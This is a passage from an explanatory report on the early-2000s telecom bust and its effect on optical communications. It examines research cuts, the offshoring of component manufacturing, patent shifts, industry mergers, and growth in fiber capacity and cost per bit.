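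Good researchers leave during downturns. According to the report, several prominent ones had left industry for universities in search of steadier conditions. A laboratory that loses such people cannot easily rehire them when orders return, so a budget that swings widely is likely to produce less than a constant budget with the same average.

The committee also thought that vendors were bound to prefer short projects. A carrier gains when any of its suppliers improves its equipment, so it has some reason to pay for basic research. But its competitors can buy the same equipment without having paid for the research. MCI, AT&T's long-distance rival, had invested little in research even before the breakup. A vendor can avoid this problem by keeping its results secret and choosing work that will soon improve its own products. That leaves nobody with much reason to study the network as a whole,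 and the National Research Council found that neither vendors nor carriers were prepared to take responsibility for designing it from end to end.

Other industries already shared the cost of research. American chipmakers pooled money for joint research in a consortium, SEMATECH, with some federal support at first, and cable companies set up CableLabs to develop common technology such as cable modems. The National Research Council proposed a similar body for telecom, the Advanced Telecommunications Research Activity, which would use both public and industry money.

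The evidence that companies shortened their research horizons is mostly testimony. Insiders and outside observers told the committee that 80 to 90 percent of research at the laboratories descended from the Bell System was now short-term, with returns expected within months or a couple of years. Companies keep such decisions private, and the committee could find no detailed historical data to check these estimates. The committee also found that people in industry wrote about 70 percent of the papers in a leading journal, *IEEE Transactions on Communications*, in 1970 and about 7 percent in 2003. At two large communications conferences in 2005, American companies supplied 50 of the 1,352 papers, and Lucent supplied six.

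Publication counts measure research only indirectly. One reviewer of the report suggested that companies were recording more of their research in patents and technical standards rather than in papers. The committee thought a real decline in research was much more likely. But academic publishing had also grown, which lowers industry's share even if industry publishes as much as before. The two conferences also covered communications in general, and a researcher working on lasers or amplifiers would have been more likely to go to the Optical Fiber Communication conference. The paper counts are therefore better evidence that industry cut back on communications research in general than that it cut back on optical components.

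### How much of the decline came from the bust

If the 1984 breakup started the decline, the bust can explain only part of it. The report's own figures, from the telecom scholar Michael Noll, complicate this account. Noll counted about 1,200 researchers in the Bell System's laboratories in 1981 and about 1,920 in the successor companies in 1997, before the number fell to 1,570 in 2001. R&D spending by these companies rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. Consumer prices nearly doubled over those 20 years, so if Noll did not adjust for inflation, real spending hardly changed.

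Research headcount at the Bell companies therefore grew by 60 percent after the breakup, then fell by 18 percent between 1997 and 2001, which were mostly boom years. The kind of research seems to have changed before headcount fell. According to the National Research Council, Bell Labs began to retreat from open-ended work when it faced new competition after 1984, and the shift continued while the number of researchers was still rising.

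The boom helped to hide this change. New carriers bought so much equipment in the 1990s that vendors could afford large laboratories, and telecom research seemed to continue much as it had under the monopoly. When the orders stopped, much of the research money disappeared too. The peak of 2000 and 2001 is therefore a poor baseline, because a large part of the R&D that companies later cut had existed only because of orders that could not have lasted.

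The causes also differ by type of research. JDS Uniphase's cuts and the fall in venture funding were so large, and followed the bust so closely, that the bust is almost enough to explain them. Long-term research was already declining for other reasons, and the bust sped up the decline. AT&T's budget falls between these two cases.

The effect of losing long-term research is harder to judge. The committee warned that the United States could run out of new ideas "within the next decade or perhaps even sooner" if it did not invest more. Yet the National Research Council also reported that better error correction, which lets a receiver repair damaged data, had significantly increased the capacity and range of optical links over the previous five or six years, a period that included the whole bust. The committee attributed this to industry still using older discoveries. That is plausible, but it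 means nobody could have tested the warning in 2006.

The Bell System was slow to adopt some of its laboratories' inventions and never adopted others, because as a monopoly it was under little pressure to offer anything new. The committee did not want to bring that system back, and credited competition with moving innovations to market faster. Less long-term research could therefore have coincided with faster progress in the networks people used, at least for a while.

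### Public money and research abroad

American public funding did not fill the gap. In the federal budget for 2006, 11 agencies were to spend $328 million on large-scale networking, the category most likely to contain telecom research. Without the National Institutes of Health, whose share went at least partly to networks for medical research, the figure was $230 million. JDS Uniphase alone had cut its annual R&D budget by about that much between 2001 and 2005. The two sums paid for different kinds of work, but the comparison suggests how small the public effort was.

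The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that had commissioned the report, was increasing its support. In 2004 it announced a $40 million annual program for network research, about half the amount AT&T had cut. Most of the program's topics, such as wireless and sensor networks, had little to do with optical components. The foundation was also rejecting at least 90 percent of proposals to its telecom programs. In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded a consortium on all-optical networks that included Bell Labs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it was now moving toward more immediate military needs.

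Universities took in some of the researchers who left industry, but they had never been strong in telecom because the Bell System had done so much of the research itself. Few had the equipment to study a large network, and most of their researchers had chosen subjects they could study in a small laboratory, such as semiconductors and signal processing. Universities were therefore probably better places to continue research on components than on whole networks.

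Several other countries still made their telephone companies pay for research, much as American regulators once had. Japanese law required the carrier NTT to fund research. France required France Telecom to spend 4 percent of its revenue on R&D in 2003, and a Korean ministry could recommend that carriers contribute a share of their revenue. Such rules tie research funding to carriers' revenue, which is steadier than their suppliers' revenue.

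Governments abroad also spent money directly. Japan's national communications institute had a budget of more than $500 million, almost all of it public. The European Union set aside €284 million for telecom research in its 2004 and 2005 funding rounds. About half of that was for mobile and wireless systems, while a program for widespread broadband got €65 million. For China, the National Research Council cited a company, the system vendor Huawei, which was spending 10 percent of its revenue on R&D in 2004.

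These figures cover only a year or two of foreign funding, so they cannot show whether it rose as American companies cut back. They also combine optics with the rest of telecom. Subtracting them from the American losses would not give the world's shortfall. They do show that much of the world's telecom research had funding that did not depend on American component sales. Some of that money went to American professors, from Huawei, Toshiba and Samsung, and their universities sometimes had to share or give up ownership of the resulting inventions.

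## Where production, firms and inventors went

Component makers had less money for research, and falling prices changed which research was worth doing. In the 1980s and 1990s a firm won orders by being first to sell a better component, but after 2000 its components had to be cheap.

A firm could cut costs by developing photonic integration, which puts several optical functions on one chip and leaves fewer parts to assemble, or by building its existing designs where wages were low. According to the National Research Council's *Optics and Photonics* (2013), most component makers shifted manufacturing from the United States to developing countries, mainly in East Asia, between 2000 and 2006.

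### The cost model

*Changing Paths* (Fuchs and Kirchain, 2007) compared these choices using a detailed model of factory costs. Fuchs and Kirchain published a revised version in 2010 as *Design for Location*. The 2007 version drew on more than 100 interviews and on production data from firms along the supply chain. The 16 participating component makers held more than half of the market in 2005.

The main comparison is between two ways of combining a laser that emits near 1.55 micrometers with its modulator. The older design mounts them as separate chips in one package, while the integrated design builds both on a single piece of indium phosphide, a semiconductor. The integrated chip was smaller and possibly more reliable, but telecom customers did not yet need either advantage, so they had little reason to pay more for it.

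The model covers every step of production, with about 25 inputs for each, such as how long the step takes, what materials it uses, how often the machine is down, and the yield (the share of units that survive the step). From these, Fuchs and Kirchain could calculate how many machines and workers and how much floor space a factory needed for a given output, and therefore what each unit cost.

Only 3.9 percent of the separate lasers, 7.9 percent of the separate modulators and 2.3 percent of the integrated chips worked after all the production steps. The integrated design was at less of a disadvantage than these yields suggest, because the older design needed both a working laser and a working modulator. A factory had to start about 43 integrated chips to get one that worked, and about 38 lasers and modulators in total to get a working pair. Packaging, assembly and testing cost more than making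 the chip, and the integrated design needed less of all three.

In an American factory making 30,000 units a year, the integrated design cost $92, or 14 percent, less per unit than the older one. A firm that had to stay in the United States therefore had good reason to integrate.

Fuchs and Kirchain then changed the inputs to represent a factory in a lower-wage part of East Asia, based on what they had seen at plants in mainland China, Taiwan, Thailand and Malaysia.

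| Input | United States | Developing East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Working days per year | 240 | 360 |
| Shifts per day | Three of 8 hours | Two of 12 hours |
| Hourly wage with benefits | $15.00 | $2.60 |
| Paid breaks per day | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Unpaid breaks per day | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Discount rate (the yearly cost of capital) | 10% | 16% |

The East Asian wage is an average of wages ranging from about $0.57 an hour in mainland China to $4.51 in Taiwan. Both designs became much cheaper with these inputs.

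| Design and location | Cost per unit, compared with separate chips made in the United States |
|---|---|
| Integrated chip, United States | $92 lower |
| Separate chips, East Asia | $193 lower |
| Integrated chip, East Asia, if yields matched American ones | $276 lower |

An American firm could therefore save $92 by integrating at home or $193 by moving its old product abroad. Both savings came largely from spending less on labor and materials, so a firm that had already moved abroad had less to gain from integration.

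Low wages made the older design cheaper only because firms could not also make the integrated chip in East Asia. With American yields, an integrated chip made there would have been the cheapest option by $83. But production engineers told Fuchs and Kirchain that they expected the yield, already very low, to fall further, and output to stop altogether without design engineers nearby to solve problems.

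Lower wages explain only part of the $193 saving per unit, because the older design used about $155 of labor per unit in the United States. Much of the rest presumably came from running the factory 360 days a year, which spreads the cost of its machines over more units.

### Why firms did not do both

A firm could have closed the gap by improving its yield at home. Fuchs and Kirchain calculated that the American yield of the integrated chip would have to rise from 2.3 to 3.3 percent, a 43 percent increase, for the chip to undercut the older design made in East Asia at every volume. Getting one more good chip per hundred would have taken large improvements throughout the process. Products lasted only about three years, and a new design often replaced an old one before the old one's yield had settled. For a firm losing money, moving production was a quicker and safer way to save.

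A firm could also have made its old products abroad and kept a second factory at home for integrated ones, but the market was too small. The cost per unit fell little beyond about 30,000 units a year, the size of the entire market for this device in 2001, so a firm with two factories would have had to sell below cost. A four-year MIT study, reported in *Electronics-photonics must converge* (2005), similarly concluded that optical communications would prosper only with devices that were cheaper to make and sold in much larger volumes.

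Further integration did not solve the problem. Fuchs and Kirchain also considered a transmitter whose chip included an isolator, a part that stops reflected light from getting back into the laser. Nobody sold such a chip yet, so they assumed, in its favor, that adding the isolator would cost nothing. Even then, at 100,000 units a year, a transmitter with a separate isolator would be cheaper if its maker assembled it in East Asia and bought materials there for 35 percent less. Two interviewees at different firms thought savings of that size were realistic.

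All of these figures are rough. Almost no Western firm was making lasers in low-wage countries, so Fuchs and Kirchain had to assume that laser factories there would differ from American ones in the same ways as assembly plants did. They checked that the model gave the right numbers of machines and workers for each firm, but checked unit costs only to within an order of magnitude. The ranking is better supported than the dollar amounts. Fuchs and Kirchain later reported the same basic result in *Design for Location*, using data on 10 component makers, with more than 150 production steps for each design. Eight of the 10 were headquartered in the United States, and seven of those had moved production abroad and were making the older design there.

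The National Research Council names Infinera, Kotura and Luxtera among the few companies that kept all their manufacturing in the United States, and notes that most of these companies were start-ups funded by venture capital or government grants for small businesses. Fuchs (2017) makes the same point in *Global Manufacturing and the Future of Technology*. The companies with the most experience making components therefore mostly moved production abroad, probably because they had existing products to move and shareholders who wanted lower costs soon.

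### Know-how that was hard to move

Much of the skill needed to make optical components was tacit, meaning that workers had it but could not easily write it down. Machines helped workers align a laser with its lens, but the workers still did the job by hand, and more powerful lasers needed more careful alignment. Most firms sent one or two American workers to teach these techniques at their new plants. One firm sent a whole team for two weeks, without success.

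Engineers' knowledge was also tied to the factory. Many faults showed up only when workers tested the finished product, so it was hard to tell which production step had caused them. A line making the most advanced chips could run for days without producing a good one. Design, production and test engineers were needed on the factory floor several times a day, which was hard to arrange from another continent. In East Asia, machines also stayed broken for one to three days at a time because the people who knew how to repair them were in the United States or Japan.

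These problems mattered much less for simple products. One firm took six months to requalify its product after a move, but then matched or beat its American yields at every step. Others did worse after moving. The six firms whose assembly plants Fuchs and Kirchain studied were still making mainly low-performance products in East Asia, and the one with a slightly more advanced transmitter was considering bringing it back.

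The firms still had the designs, so they could in principle have restored their old production lines at home. But the workers who aligned lasers in 2000 had probably found other jobs by 2005, and there was often no manual for training replacements.

### Patents and inventors

Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016), in *Gains from others’ losses*, tested whether firms that moved manufacturing offshore changed what they invented. They studied patents at the 28 leading American makers of optical components for telecom and traced where the inventors went. When firms moved, they patented less in photonic integration and more in everything else.

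Most of the inventors left for firms outside the industry and stopped working on integration. Of the inventors who had worked on integration at the offshoring firms, an important minority went to one company that had kept its production in the United States and later dominated the field. This description best fits Infinera, a California start-up that built its business on integration. Infinera (2016) dates its first shipments of large-scale photonic integrated circuits to 2005, when most of its older competitors were moving production offshore.

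The decline in integration patents is the most reliable of these findings because it also appears in accounts of earlier drafts. Other details changed from draft to draft. The National Research Council, citing a 2011 draft, reported that moving assembly alone was associated with fewer integration patents, and that firms that also moved fabrication (making the chips themselves) patented less in every kind of optical component. *“Recoupling” Manufacturing and Innovation*, an article by the American economic-development organization SSTI, describes a draft in which each extra year with both activities offshore was associated with 0.59 fewer integration patents, an effect that was statistically significant only once fabrication had moved. Because these details changed, it is less certain that offshoring firms patented more in other areas.

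Sources also conflict on which firms had moved fabrication. Fuchs and Kirchain wrote that Agilent was the only American or European firm that made its chips outside its home region. The National Research Council lists Agilent, JDS Uniphase, Bookham, Finisar and Infineon as the largest American producers in 2005, though Infineon was German. It reports that all but JDS Uniphase had moved at least some fabrication to East Asia. The two sources may define fabrication differently. With only 28 firms, classifying a few of them differently could change the result.

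Offshoring may not have caused the fall in integration patents. A firm in serious trouble might have moved its factories and canceled its long-term projects for the same reason. The draft that SSTI described makes this less likely, because it adjusted for each firm's revenue and R&D spending, the bust itself and total American patenting in integration. But a firm that had already given up on integration would also have found it easier to move, since it no longer needed its engineers beside the production line. The interviews and the cost model make it plausible that offshoring had some effect of its own, but its size is much harder to tell because the bust hit all of these firms at about the same time.

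Patent counts are also an imperfect record of inventions. The National Research Council points out that they give a trivial patent the same weight as an important one, and that the address on a patent is the owner's, which may not be where the inventor worked. A company may keep a manufacturing improvement secret instead of patenting it, and the skill of aligning a laser by hand would rarely appear in a patent. Patent counts could therefore miss much of the knowledge that firms found hardest to move.

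The bust did not cause every inventor's departure, because many people patent for a few years and then become managers or change fields, even in a boom. Engineers who left for other industries also brought useful skills in semiconductor processing, so those industries probably benefited even though optical components lost expertise.

### Mergers

The cost model also suggests why component makers merged. In the model, the cost of an integrated chip fell by 15 percent as output rose from 10,000 to 30,000 units a year. If three firms had split the 2001 market equally, each would have paid about 18 percent more per chip than a single supplier. There were far more than three firms, as the National Research Council estimates that 200 to 300 optical component companies had venture funding in 2000.

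System vendors and other large companies sold their component divisions first. Bookham, a British company, bought Marconi's and Nortel's in 2002. Avanex, a California start-up, took over Alcatel's in 2003, along with Corning's photonics business. Finisar, which made transceivers, bought Infineon's fiber-optics business in 2005.

The larger mergers came later. Bookham and Avanex merged in 2009 to form Oclaro, which merged with Opnext, a former Hitachi business, in 2012. JDS Uniphase split in 2015 into Viavi, which makes test equipment, and Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical components. Lumentum bought Oclaro in 2018. II-VI, a maker of optical materials, bought Finisar in 2019 and later bought the laser company Coherent, whose name it took in 2022. Nokia bought Infinera in 2025.

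Lumentum and Coherent, two of the main suppliers of optical components today, inherited much of what remained of the boom-era industry. A merger can keep a design team together when its company could not have survived alone, but much of the saving usually comes from closing duplicate factories and laboratories. Because the mergers happened slowly, more teams probably kept working in parallel for longer, though for years most of them were too small to be efficient.

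### Other markets for lasers

Some firms found other uses for their technology. The National Research Council reports that the optics companies that survived the bust diversified into biotechnology, energy, imaging and defense. IPG Photonics, for example, sold fiber amplifiers to telecom companies during the boom, then concentrated on fiber lasers for cutting and welding metal. A fiber laser works much like a fiber amplifier, but it produces its own powerful beam rather than strengthening a signal.

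These markets were too small to replace telecom. The National Research Council cites an estimate for 2009 and 2010 that valued the lasers used in telecom, e-commerce and information technology at $3.2 billion, those used in transportation, including vehicle manufacturing, at $1.3 billion, and those used in biomedicine at $400 million. The transportation figure overstates the opportunity for telecom component makers, because many of the lasers in vehicle factories were carbon dioxide lasers, which these companies had no special skill in making.

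Investors moved on as well. More than 40 financial analysts followed JDS Uniphase in 2000, but only three still did when the National Research Council wrote its report. By then 30 followed First Solar, a maker of solar panels, and 50 followed Cree, which made chips for LED lighting. Both industries use semiconductor manufacturing methods, so they could employ some of the people who had worked on optical components, though their new work would not necessarily help fiber optics.

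### Lost expertise and the growth of East Asian engineering

The National Research Council did not think the United States had lost its ability to innovate in photonic integration. Start-ups and universities had taken over from the firms that left, and computing companies had become interested because they wanted optical links inside and between computers. Intel, for instance, had set up a center at the University of Washington for designing and making optical chips.

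Fuchs and Kirchain had been more worried, fearing that American firms were losing both the incentive and the ability to develop chips that the computer industry would one day need in very large numbers. Infinera's later history suggests that one well-funded specialist could preserve much of that ability. But depending on so few firms was risky. If Infinera had run out of money in 2004, its engineers would have had few other places to continue the work.

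The technology's progress depends less on which country did the work than on whether anyone did it. American organizations filed fewer U.S. patents on optical components each year from 2001 to 2004, but Japanese organizations filed more. Fuchs and Kirchain's early conversations with American firms also suggested that Japanese competitors might be well ahead in integrated designs. Japanese firms had stronger incentives to keep manufacturing at home and more government support for optical research, so they may have been under less pressure to choose between the two.

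Research elsewhere in East Asia was growing much faster. By 2003, researchers in China, Korea, Taiwan and Singapore together published more papers on optical components than researchers in Japan. By 2005, they had caught up with Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom combined. These counts do not measure the quality of the papers. Offshoring may have contributed to the rise by giving local engineers practical experience, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the rise began around 2000, before most of the factories had moved.

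Some of the move to East Asia would probably have happened without a bust. The American share of world solar cell production fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 6 percent in 2009, while the industry was growing. Flat-panel display production also moved, from Japan to Korea and Taiwan, though financial trouble helped at both steps. Korean firms got their opening in 1991, when Japanese firms could not raise money for new factories, and Taiwanese firms got theirs during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, when Korean firms were short of capital. The telecom bust may likewise have sped up a move that lower costs already encouraged.

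Moving production does not always redirect research. Fuchs's 2006 doctoral thesis, *The impact of manufacturing offshore on technology development paths*, compared optical components with cars. As with optical components, the newer car design was cheaper to make in the United States and the older one in East Asia, but Fuchs did not find that offshoring had changed the path of car technology. Optical components were unusually vulnerable to such a change because the market could support only one factory per firm and engineers had to work next to the production line.

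Fuchs and Kirchain thought both conditions could change as production methods became more standardized and engineers in China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand learned to develop advanced components themselves. Integrated chips made there could then be cheaper than anything American factories produced, so the low costs that had drawn firms away from integration would give them a reason to return to it.

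## Whether fiber capacity and cost improved more slowly after 2001

Research cuts and factory moves may not have slowed the technology, and whether it slowed depends on the measure used. The laboratory record is the highest data rate sent through one fiber in an experiment. Commercial capacity is the highest data rate that a system on sale can carry on one fiber with all its wavelengths in use. The rate per wavelength is the data rate of a single channel. Cost per bit is the price of equipment divided by the data rate it provides.

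After 2001, commercial fiber capacity grew much more slowly than during the boom, and laboratory capacity records probably did too. The data rate per wavelength kept growing at its earlier pace, and cost per bit fell at least about as fast as before.

### Capacity of systems on sale

Essiambre and Tkach of Bell Labs reported in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) that the capacity of a single fiber had risen 10,000-fold in three decades, but only about tenfold in the last of them. Capacity therefore grew about a thousandfold over the first two decades, or about 41 percent a year. In the third decade, roughly the one after the bust, it grew about 26 percent a year. At the earlier rate, it would have risen about 32-fold in that decade instead of tenfold.

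The 41 percent average hides large swings. Winzer (2016), in *From first fibers to mode-division multiplexing*, gives capacities for several early and recent systems. Combined with figures from Alferness and from Winzer's article in Optics & Photonics News (2015), they give these approximate growth rates:

| Period | Capacity of one fiber (per second) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1986 | 45 megabits to 3.4 gigabits | 62% |
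| 1986 to about 1995 | 3.4 to 20 gigabits | 22% |
| About 1995 to 1998 | 20 to 400 gigabits | 170% |
| 1998 to about 2013 | 400 gigabits to 10–20 terabits | 24–30% |
| 2013 to 2016 | 20 to 70 terabits | 52% |

The 1986 figure comes from a field demonstration and the 1998 figure from Lucent's promise, so the growth rates before and after each are rough. Winzer describes the boom more cautiously, as about five years in which commercial capacity doubled annually. The last row overstates recent progress because the 2016 system used a second band of wavelengths, which needs its own amplifiers. If each band carried half the data, capacity within one band grew by only about 20 percent a year.

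Capacity jumped in the late 1970s and 1980s, when carriers moved to single-mode fiber, whose narrow core keeps light on one path. It jumped again in the 1990s with WDM, and grew by about 22 percent a year between the two jumps. Growth after the bust was therefore slow compared with the boom, but not compared with the decade before WDM.

### Why the WDM jump could not continue

A fiber's capacity is the number of wavelengths it carries multiplied by the data rate on each. From the first WDM systems to the one Lucent promised for 1998, the number of wavelengths rose fivefold, to 40, and the rate on each rose fourfold, to 10 gigabits per second. By 2015, a system had about 100 wavelengths at up to 200 gigabits per second each, so the rate had risen up to twentyfold since the Lucent system, but the number of wavelengths had risen only about two and a half times.

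The number of wavelengths per fiber grew more slowly because they had filled the band that amplifiers could boost. An erbium-doped amplifier typically works between 1,530 and 1,565 nanometers, a band about 4,400 gigahertz wide, which is enough for 88 channels spaced 50 gigahertz apart. Going from one channel to dozens was a huge gain, and the same band had no room for another increase that large.

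According to Winzer, the commercial rate per wavelength has historically grown by about 20 percent a year, including in the decade before 2015. The increase from 10 gigabits per second in the late 1990s to 100 in about 2010 is about the same rate of growth. On a system with 100 wavelengths, that increase alone would raise total capacity from 1 terabit per second to 10, the entire gain that Essiambre and Tkach reported for the decade.

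A large part of the slowdown would probably have happened even without the bust. Capacity could not have kept doubling every year unless the data rate per wavelength had also begun to double every year, which it had never done for long. Stronger demand might, however, have led engineers to pack the channels more tightly or add a second band sooner.

### Laboratory records

Alferness estimates that capacity in record experiments grew about 100-fold per decade, or 58 percent a year, over the last 30 years. In *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres*, Richardson, Fini and Nelson (2013) estimate that it grew tenfold every four years, or 78 percent a year, over about 40 years. They used the highest capacity reported each year in the session for last-minute results at the OFC research conference, regardless of transmission distance.

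Laboratories can report higher capacities than commercial systems because they can use short links, hand-picked components and fiber that no carrier has installed. A commercial system must work for years over hundreds of kilometers of ordinary fiber, at a price a carrier will pay, so products usually match laboratory records after a delay.

That explains why laboratories are ahead, but not why their capacity should grow so much faster for 30 years. Over that period, a hundredfold gain each decade would multiply capacity by a million, compared with 10,000 for deployed systems, so the laboratories' lead would have grown a hundredfold. Yet in September 2009, Chraplyvy's *The coming capacity crunch* put recent research demonstrations at 32 terabits per second and commercial systems at "several". If the lead was only about five- or tenfold by then, laboratories would have had to start out well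 behind the products on sale. The two trends must start from different years or kinds of system, and the laboratory figure is best read as a rule of thumb.

Laboratory capacity also grew more slowly after the bust than the long-term trend suggests. At 58 percent a year, Alcatel's transatlantic result of 3 terabits per second in March 2001 would have grown to about 150 terabits by September 2009, almost five times the 32 that Chraplyvy reported. Capacity therefore grew by at most about a third per year in between. The true rate was probably lower, because researchers can usually send more data over shorter links, so the 2001 record for those links was presumably above 3 terabits.

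Progress then picked up. Alferness describes substantial research progress in the years before about 2013, when laboratories were working on signals that carry data in the phase of light as well as its brightness. Some of the later records in Richardson and colleagues' series used fibers with several cores, each acting as a separate path. Multicore fibers do not raise the capacity of the fiber already in the ground.

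### Demand, research cuts or physics

Three causes could have slowed capacity growth, and they predict different patterns:

| Cause | When growth should slow | Laboratories compared with products |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of demand | Products slow as soon as orders collapse and recover once networks fill up | The laboratories' lead grows |
| Research cuts | Laboratories slow soon after the cuts, and products some years later | The lead shrinks as products use up older results |
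| Physical limits | Growth slows when systems approach the limit, whatever the market is doing | Laboratories slow first and products catch up |

Robert Tkach of Bell Labs wrote in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010) that interest and investment in long-distance transmission had diminished since the market collapsed, largely because WDM had provided so much capacity. Systems deployed in the early 2000s could each carry about as much as the total traffic on the network. By 2010 they were becoming full, and Tkach expected system capacity to matter again.

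Other figures from Bell Labs make this plausible. *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks*, a 2010 paper, put total traffic on the United States network at about 20 terabits per second, after a decade of growth at close to 60 percent a year. Working backward at that rate gives about 0.3 terabits per second in 2001, less than the 0.4 that the system Lucent had promised for 1998 could carry on one fiber.

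The country's traffic ran between many different cities, so a carrier needed capacity for only a fraction of it on any one route. The carrier also often had dark fiber in the same cable, which left it little reason to pay for a system with ten times the capacity.

The timing also fits an explanation based on demand. Commercial growth slowed when orders collapsed, and leading carriers started deploying systems of close to 20 terabits per second in 2013, after networks had begun to fill. Demand explains the rate per wavelength less well. Faster wavelengths were useful even to a carrier with plenty of empty fiber, because they let it connect faster routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Winzer reports that router capacity and connection speeds were growing by 40 to 60 percent a year, and that optical channels had begun to hold them back by about 2005. So there was some unmet demand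 for speed in the mid-2000s, despite the glut of total capacity.

Research cuts could explain why laboratory capacity records grew slowly after 2001, but their effect is hard to separate from that of weak demand. The same collapse in orders caused most of the cuts and also gave researchers less reason to pursue records. If the cuts themselves had done serious damage, products should have improved more slowly in later years, as the supply of laboratory results ran out. Instead, the data rate per wavelength kept growing by about 20 percent a year, partly because of coherent detection, which laboratories had studied heavily in the 1980s and then largely abandoned.

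Coherent detection also needed fast digital chips, and the semiconductor industry kept improving those through the telecom bust. More money for optics in 2002 might have brought 100-gigabit channels to market somewhat earlier, but it could not have supplied the chips. Still, matching the historical 20 percent does not prove that the cuts were harmless, because the industry might have exceeded it with boom-level budgets.

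Laboratories were several-fold ahead of products in both 2001 and 2009, but the figures are too imprecise to tell whether that lead grew or shrank. The comparison therefore does not settle whether progress slowed after 2001.

### The Shannon limit

Claude Shannon's formula from information theory gives the physical limit on how much data a channel can carry without errors. For each hertz of spectrum, the maximum in bits per second is log₂(1 + SNR), where SNR is signal power divided by noise power.

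Because of the logarithm, each equal gain in capacity requires a larger increase in signal power than the last. An SNR of 3 allows two bits per second per hertz and an SNR of 15 allows four, so that doubling takes five times the signal power. At an SNR of about 316, or 25 decibels, the limit is about 8.3 bits per second per hertz. Doubling that requires an SNR of about 100,000, more than 300 times the power.

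Engineers cannot simply increase laser power to send more data through a fiber, because intense light changes how the glass bends light, which distorts the signal. Glass that loses less light would not help much either. Winzer calculated that doubling the data per hertz from this point would require fiber that loses 0.0005 decibels per kilometer, whereas the best fiber in 2016 lost just under 0.15.

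Richardson and colleagues put the Shannon limit for standard fiber at about 10 bits per second per hertz, or around 100 terabits per second across the two bands that erbium amplifiers cover. Commercial systems in 2001 were far below it. A 10-gigabit-per-second signal in a 50-gigahertz channel carries 0.2 bits per second per hertz, a fiftieth of the limit. The Shannon limit therefore cannot explain why growth slowed after the bust. Growth slowed partly because the amplifier band filled up, which is a different and less absolute constraint.

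The limit became important later, when a commercial system with 70 terabits per second in 2016 was already at 70 percent of Richardson and colleagues' estimate and record experiments were also approaching the limit. In *The future of communications is massively parallel* (2023), Winzer described systems near the Shannon capacity of fiber as one of several severe limits on communications. Brian Smith of the component maker Lumentum warned in Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* that, even with a second band, capacity growth of 30 percent a year would exhaust a single fiber in two to three years.

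Adding still more bands would raise capacity by less than their width suggests. The low-loss range of fiber is about 12 times as wide as the main band, but Winzer doubted that capacity would rise twelvefold, because fiber loses more light outside the main band, amplifiers add more noise there, and each band needs its own components. In the earlier article, Winzer had estimated a gain of about fivefold.

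The remaining option is to use more paths, either in separate fibers or in several cores of one fiber. *Fiber-optic transmission and networking*, a 2018 review by Winzer and colleagues of the previous 20 years and the outlook for the next 20, proposes large numbers of parallel paths and closer integration of optics with electronics. Two separate systems on two fibers carry twice as much data as one but also cost about twice as much. Adding paths therefore does little to reduce the cost per bit unless manufacturers can combine the parts for many paths.

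### Cost per bit

The best long price series is in Byrne and Corrado's *Prices for Communications Equipment* (2015). They tracked prices within narrow classes of equipment, sorted by type and capacity, so that a shift toward larger systems would not look like a price increase. They report that prices of long-haul fiber equipment fell by more than 12 percent a year from 1994 to 2001 and by 12.2 percent a year from 2001 to 2009.

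The yearly values in their appendix instead show prices falling about 11 percent a year before 2001 and 16 percent a year after. The series also switches to another company's data in 2001, so it is least reliable at the year that divides the two periods. But neither version shows prices falling noticeably more slowly after the bust.

| Period | Average yearly price change, long-haul fiber equipment |
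|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | −6% |
| 1998–2001 | −16% |
| 2001–2002 | +3% |
| 2002–2005 | −26% |
| 2005–2009 | −12% |

Prices fell fastest between 2002 and 2005, when suppliers were desperate for orders. Some of the fall was probably distress pricing, in which a company accepts a lower profit, or a loss, to keep its factory running. But prices kept falling by about 12 percent a year even when component makers ran short of capacity in 2006. They should have recovered then if distress had been the main cause.

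That test is inconclusive, because profits did not recover much either. Murray (2013), in *Ethernet Deployment from an Optical Module Perspective*, reports that publicly traded makers of optical components and modules had an average net profit margin of 2 percent in 2008 and lost money in each of the next four years. Component makers may have kept selling at distressed prices for a decade.

By a rough calculation, lower margins and the move of production to East Asia could explain much of the price decline, but not all of it. By the appendix figures, equipment in 2009 cost about a quarter of what it had in 2001. If sellers' gross margins fell from 50 to 25 percent and production costs stayed the same, prices would fall by a third. If moving production to East Asia also cut costs by 29 percent, as it did for the older laser design in Fuchs and Kirchain's model, prices would fall to 47 percent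 of their 2001 level. Production costs would still have had to fall by almost half for other reasons, or about 8 percent a year. If prices instead fell by 12.2 percent a year, production costs would have had to fall by only about 4 percent a year for other reasons.

These assumptions are deliberately harsh, because Fuchs and Kirchain's saving applied to a single component. A complete system also contains electronics, software and labor that did not become 29 percent cheaper when production moved. Technical progress may still have reduced costs more slowly after the bust than prices fell. Shrinking margins and moving factories abroad could not have kept prices falling indefinitely, since a margin can fall only so far and a factory can move abroad only once.

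Transceiver prices are more direct evidence of technical change, because the designs are known. During a debate among engineers over the likely cost of 40-gigabit modules for a new Ethernet standard, Cole (2008), in *Discussion on 40G for => 10 km SMF*, collected earlier prices to test the optimists' forecasts. The price of a 10-gigabit module fell to a third in the three years after 2000, or about 31 percent a year. From 2002 to 2008 it fell to about a sixth, or 26 percent a year. The price of the 40-gigabit modules introduced later fell by a factor of 2.5 in their first three years, also about 26 percent a year.

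None of these periods provides a clean baseline from before the bust, since even the first includes the worst of the slump. But prices were still falling quickly in 2008, long after the excess inventory had gone. Cole's comparison from 2002 to 2008 also includes a change from a telecom module to a cheaper Ethernet module, so redesign accounted for part of the decline.

Larger production runs also helped. Cole cites a rule that making ten times as many modules halves the cost, so a sixfold price cut would require nearly 400 times the volume. Atsushi Takai, who was on the other side of the argument, remembered the early fall in 10-gigabit costs as larger than expected and independent of volume. But in a slide included in Murray's presentation, the transceiver maker Finisar credits volume. The 10-gigabit type became as cheap as customers wanted only after ten years, six successive module designs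 and more than a million modules.

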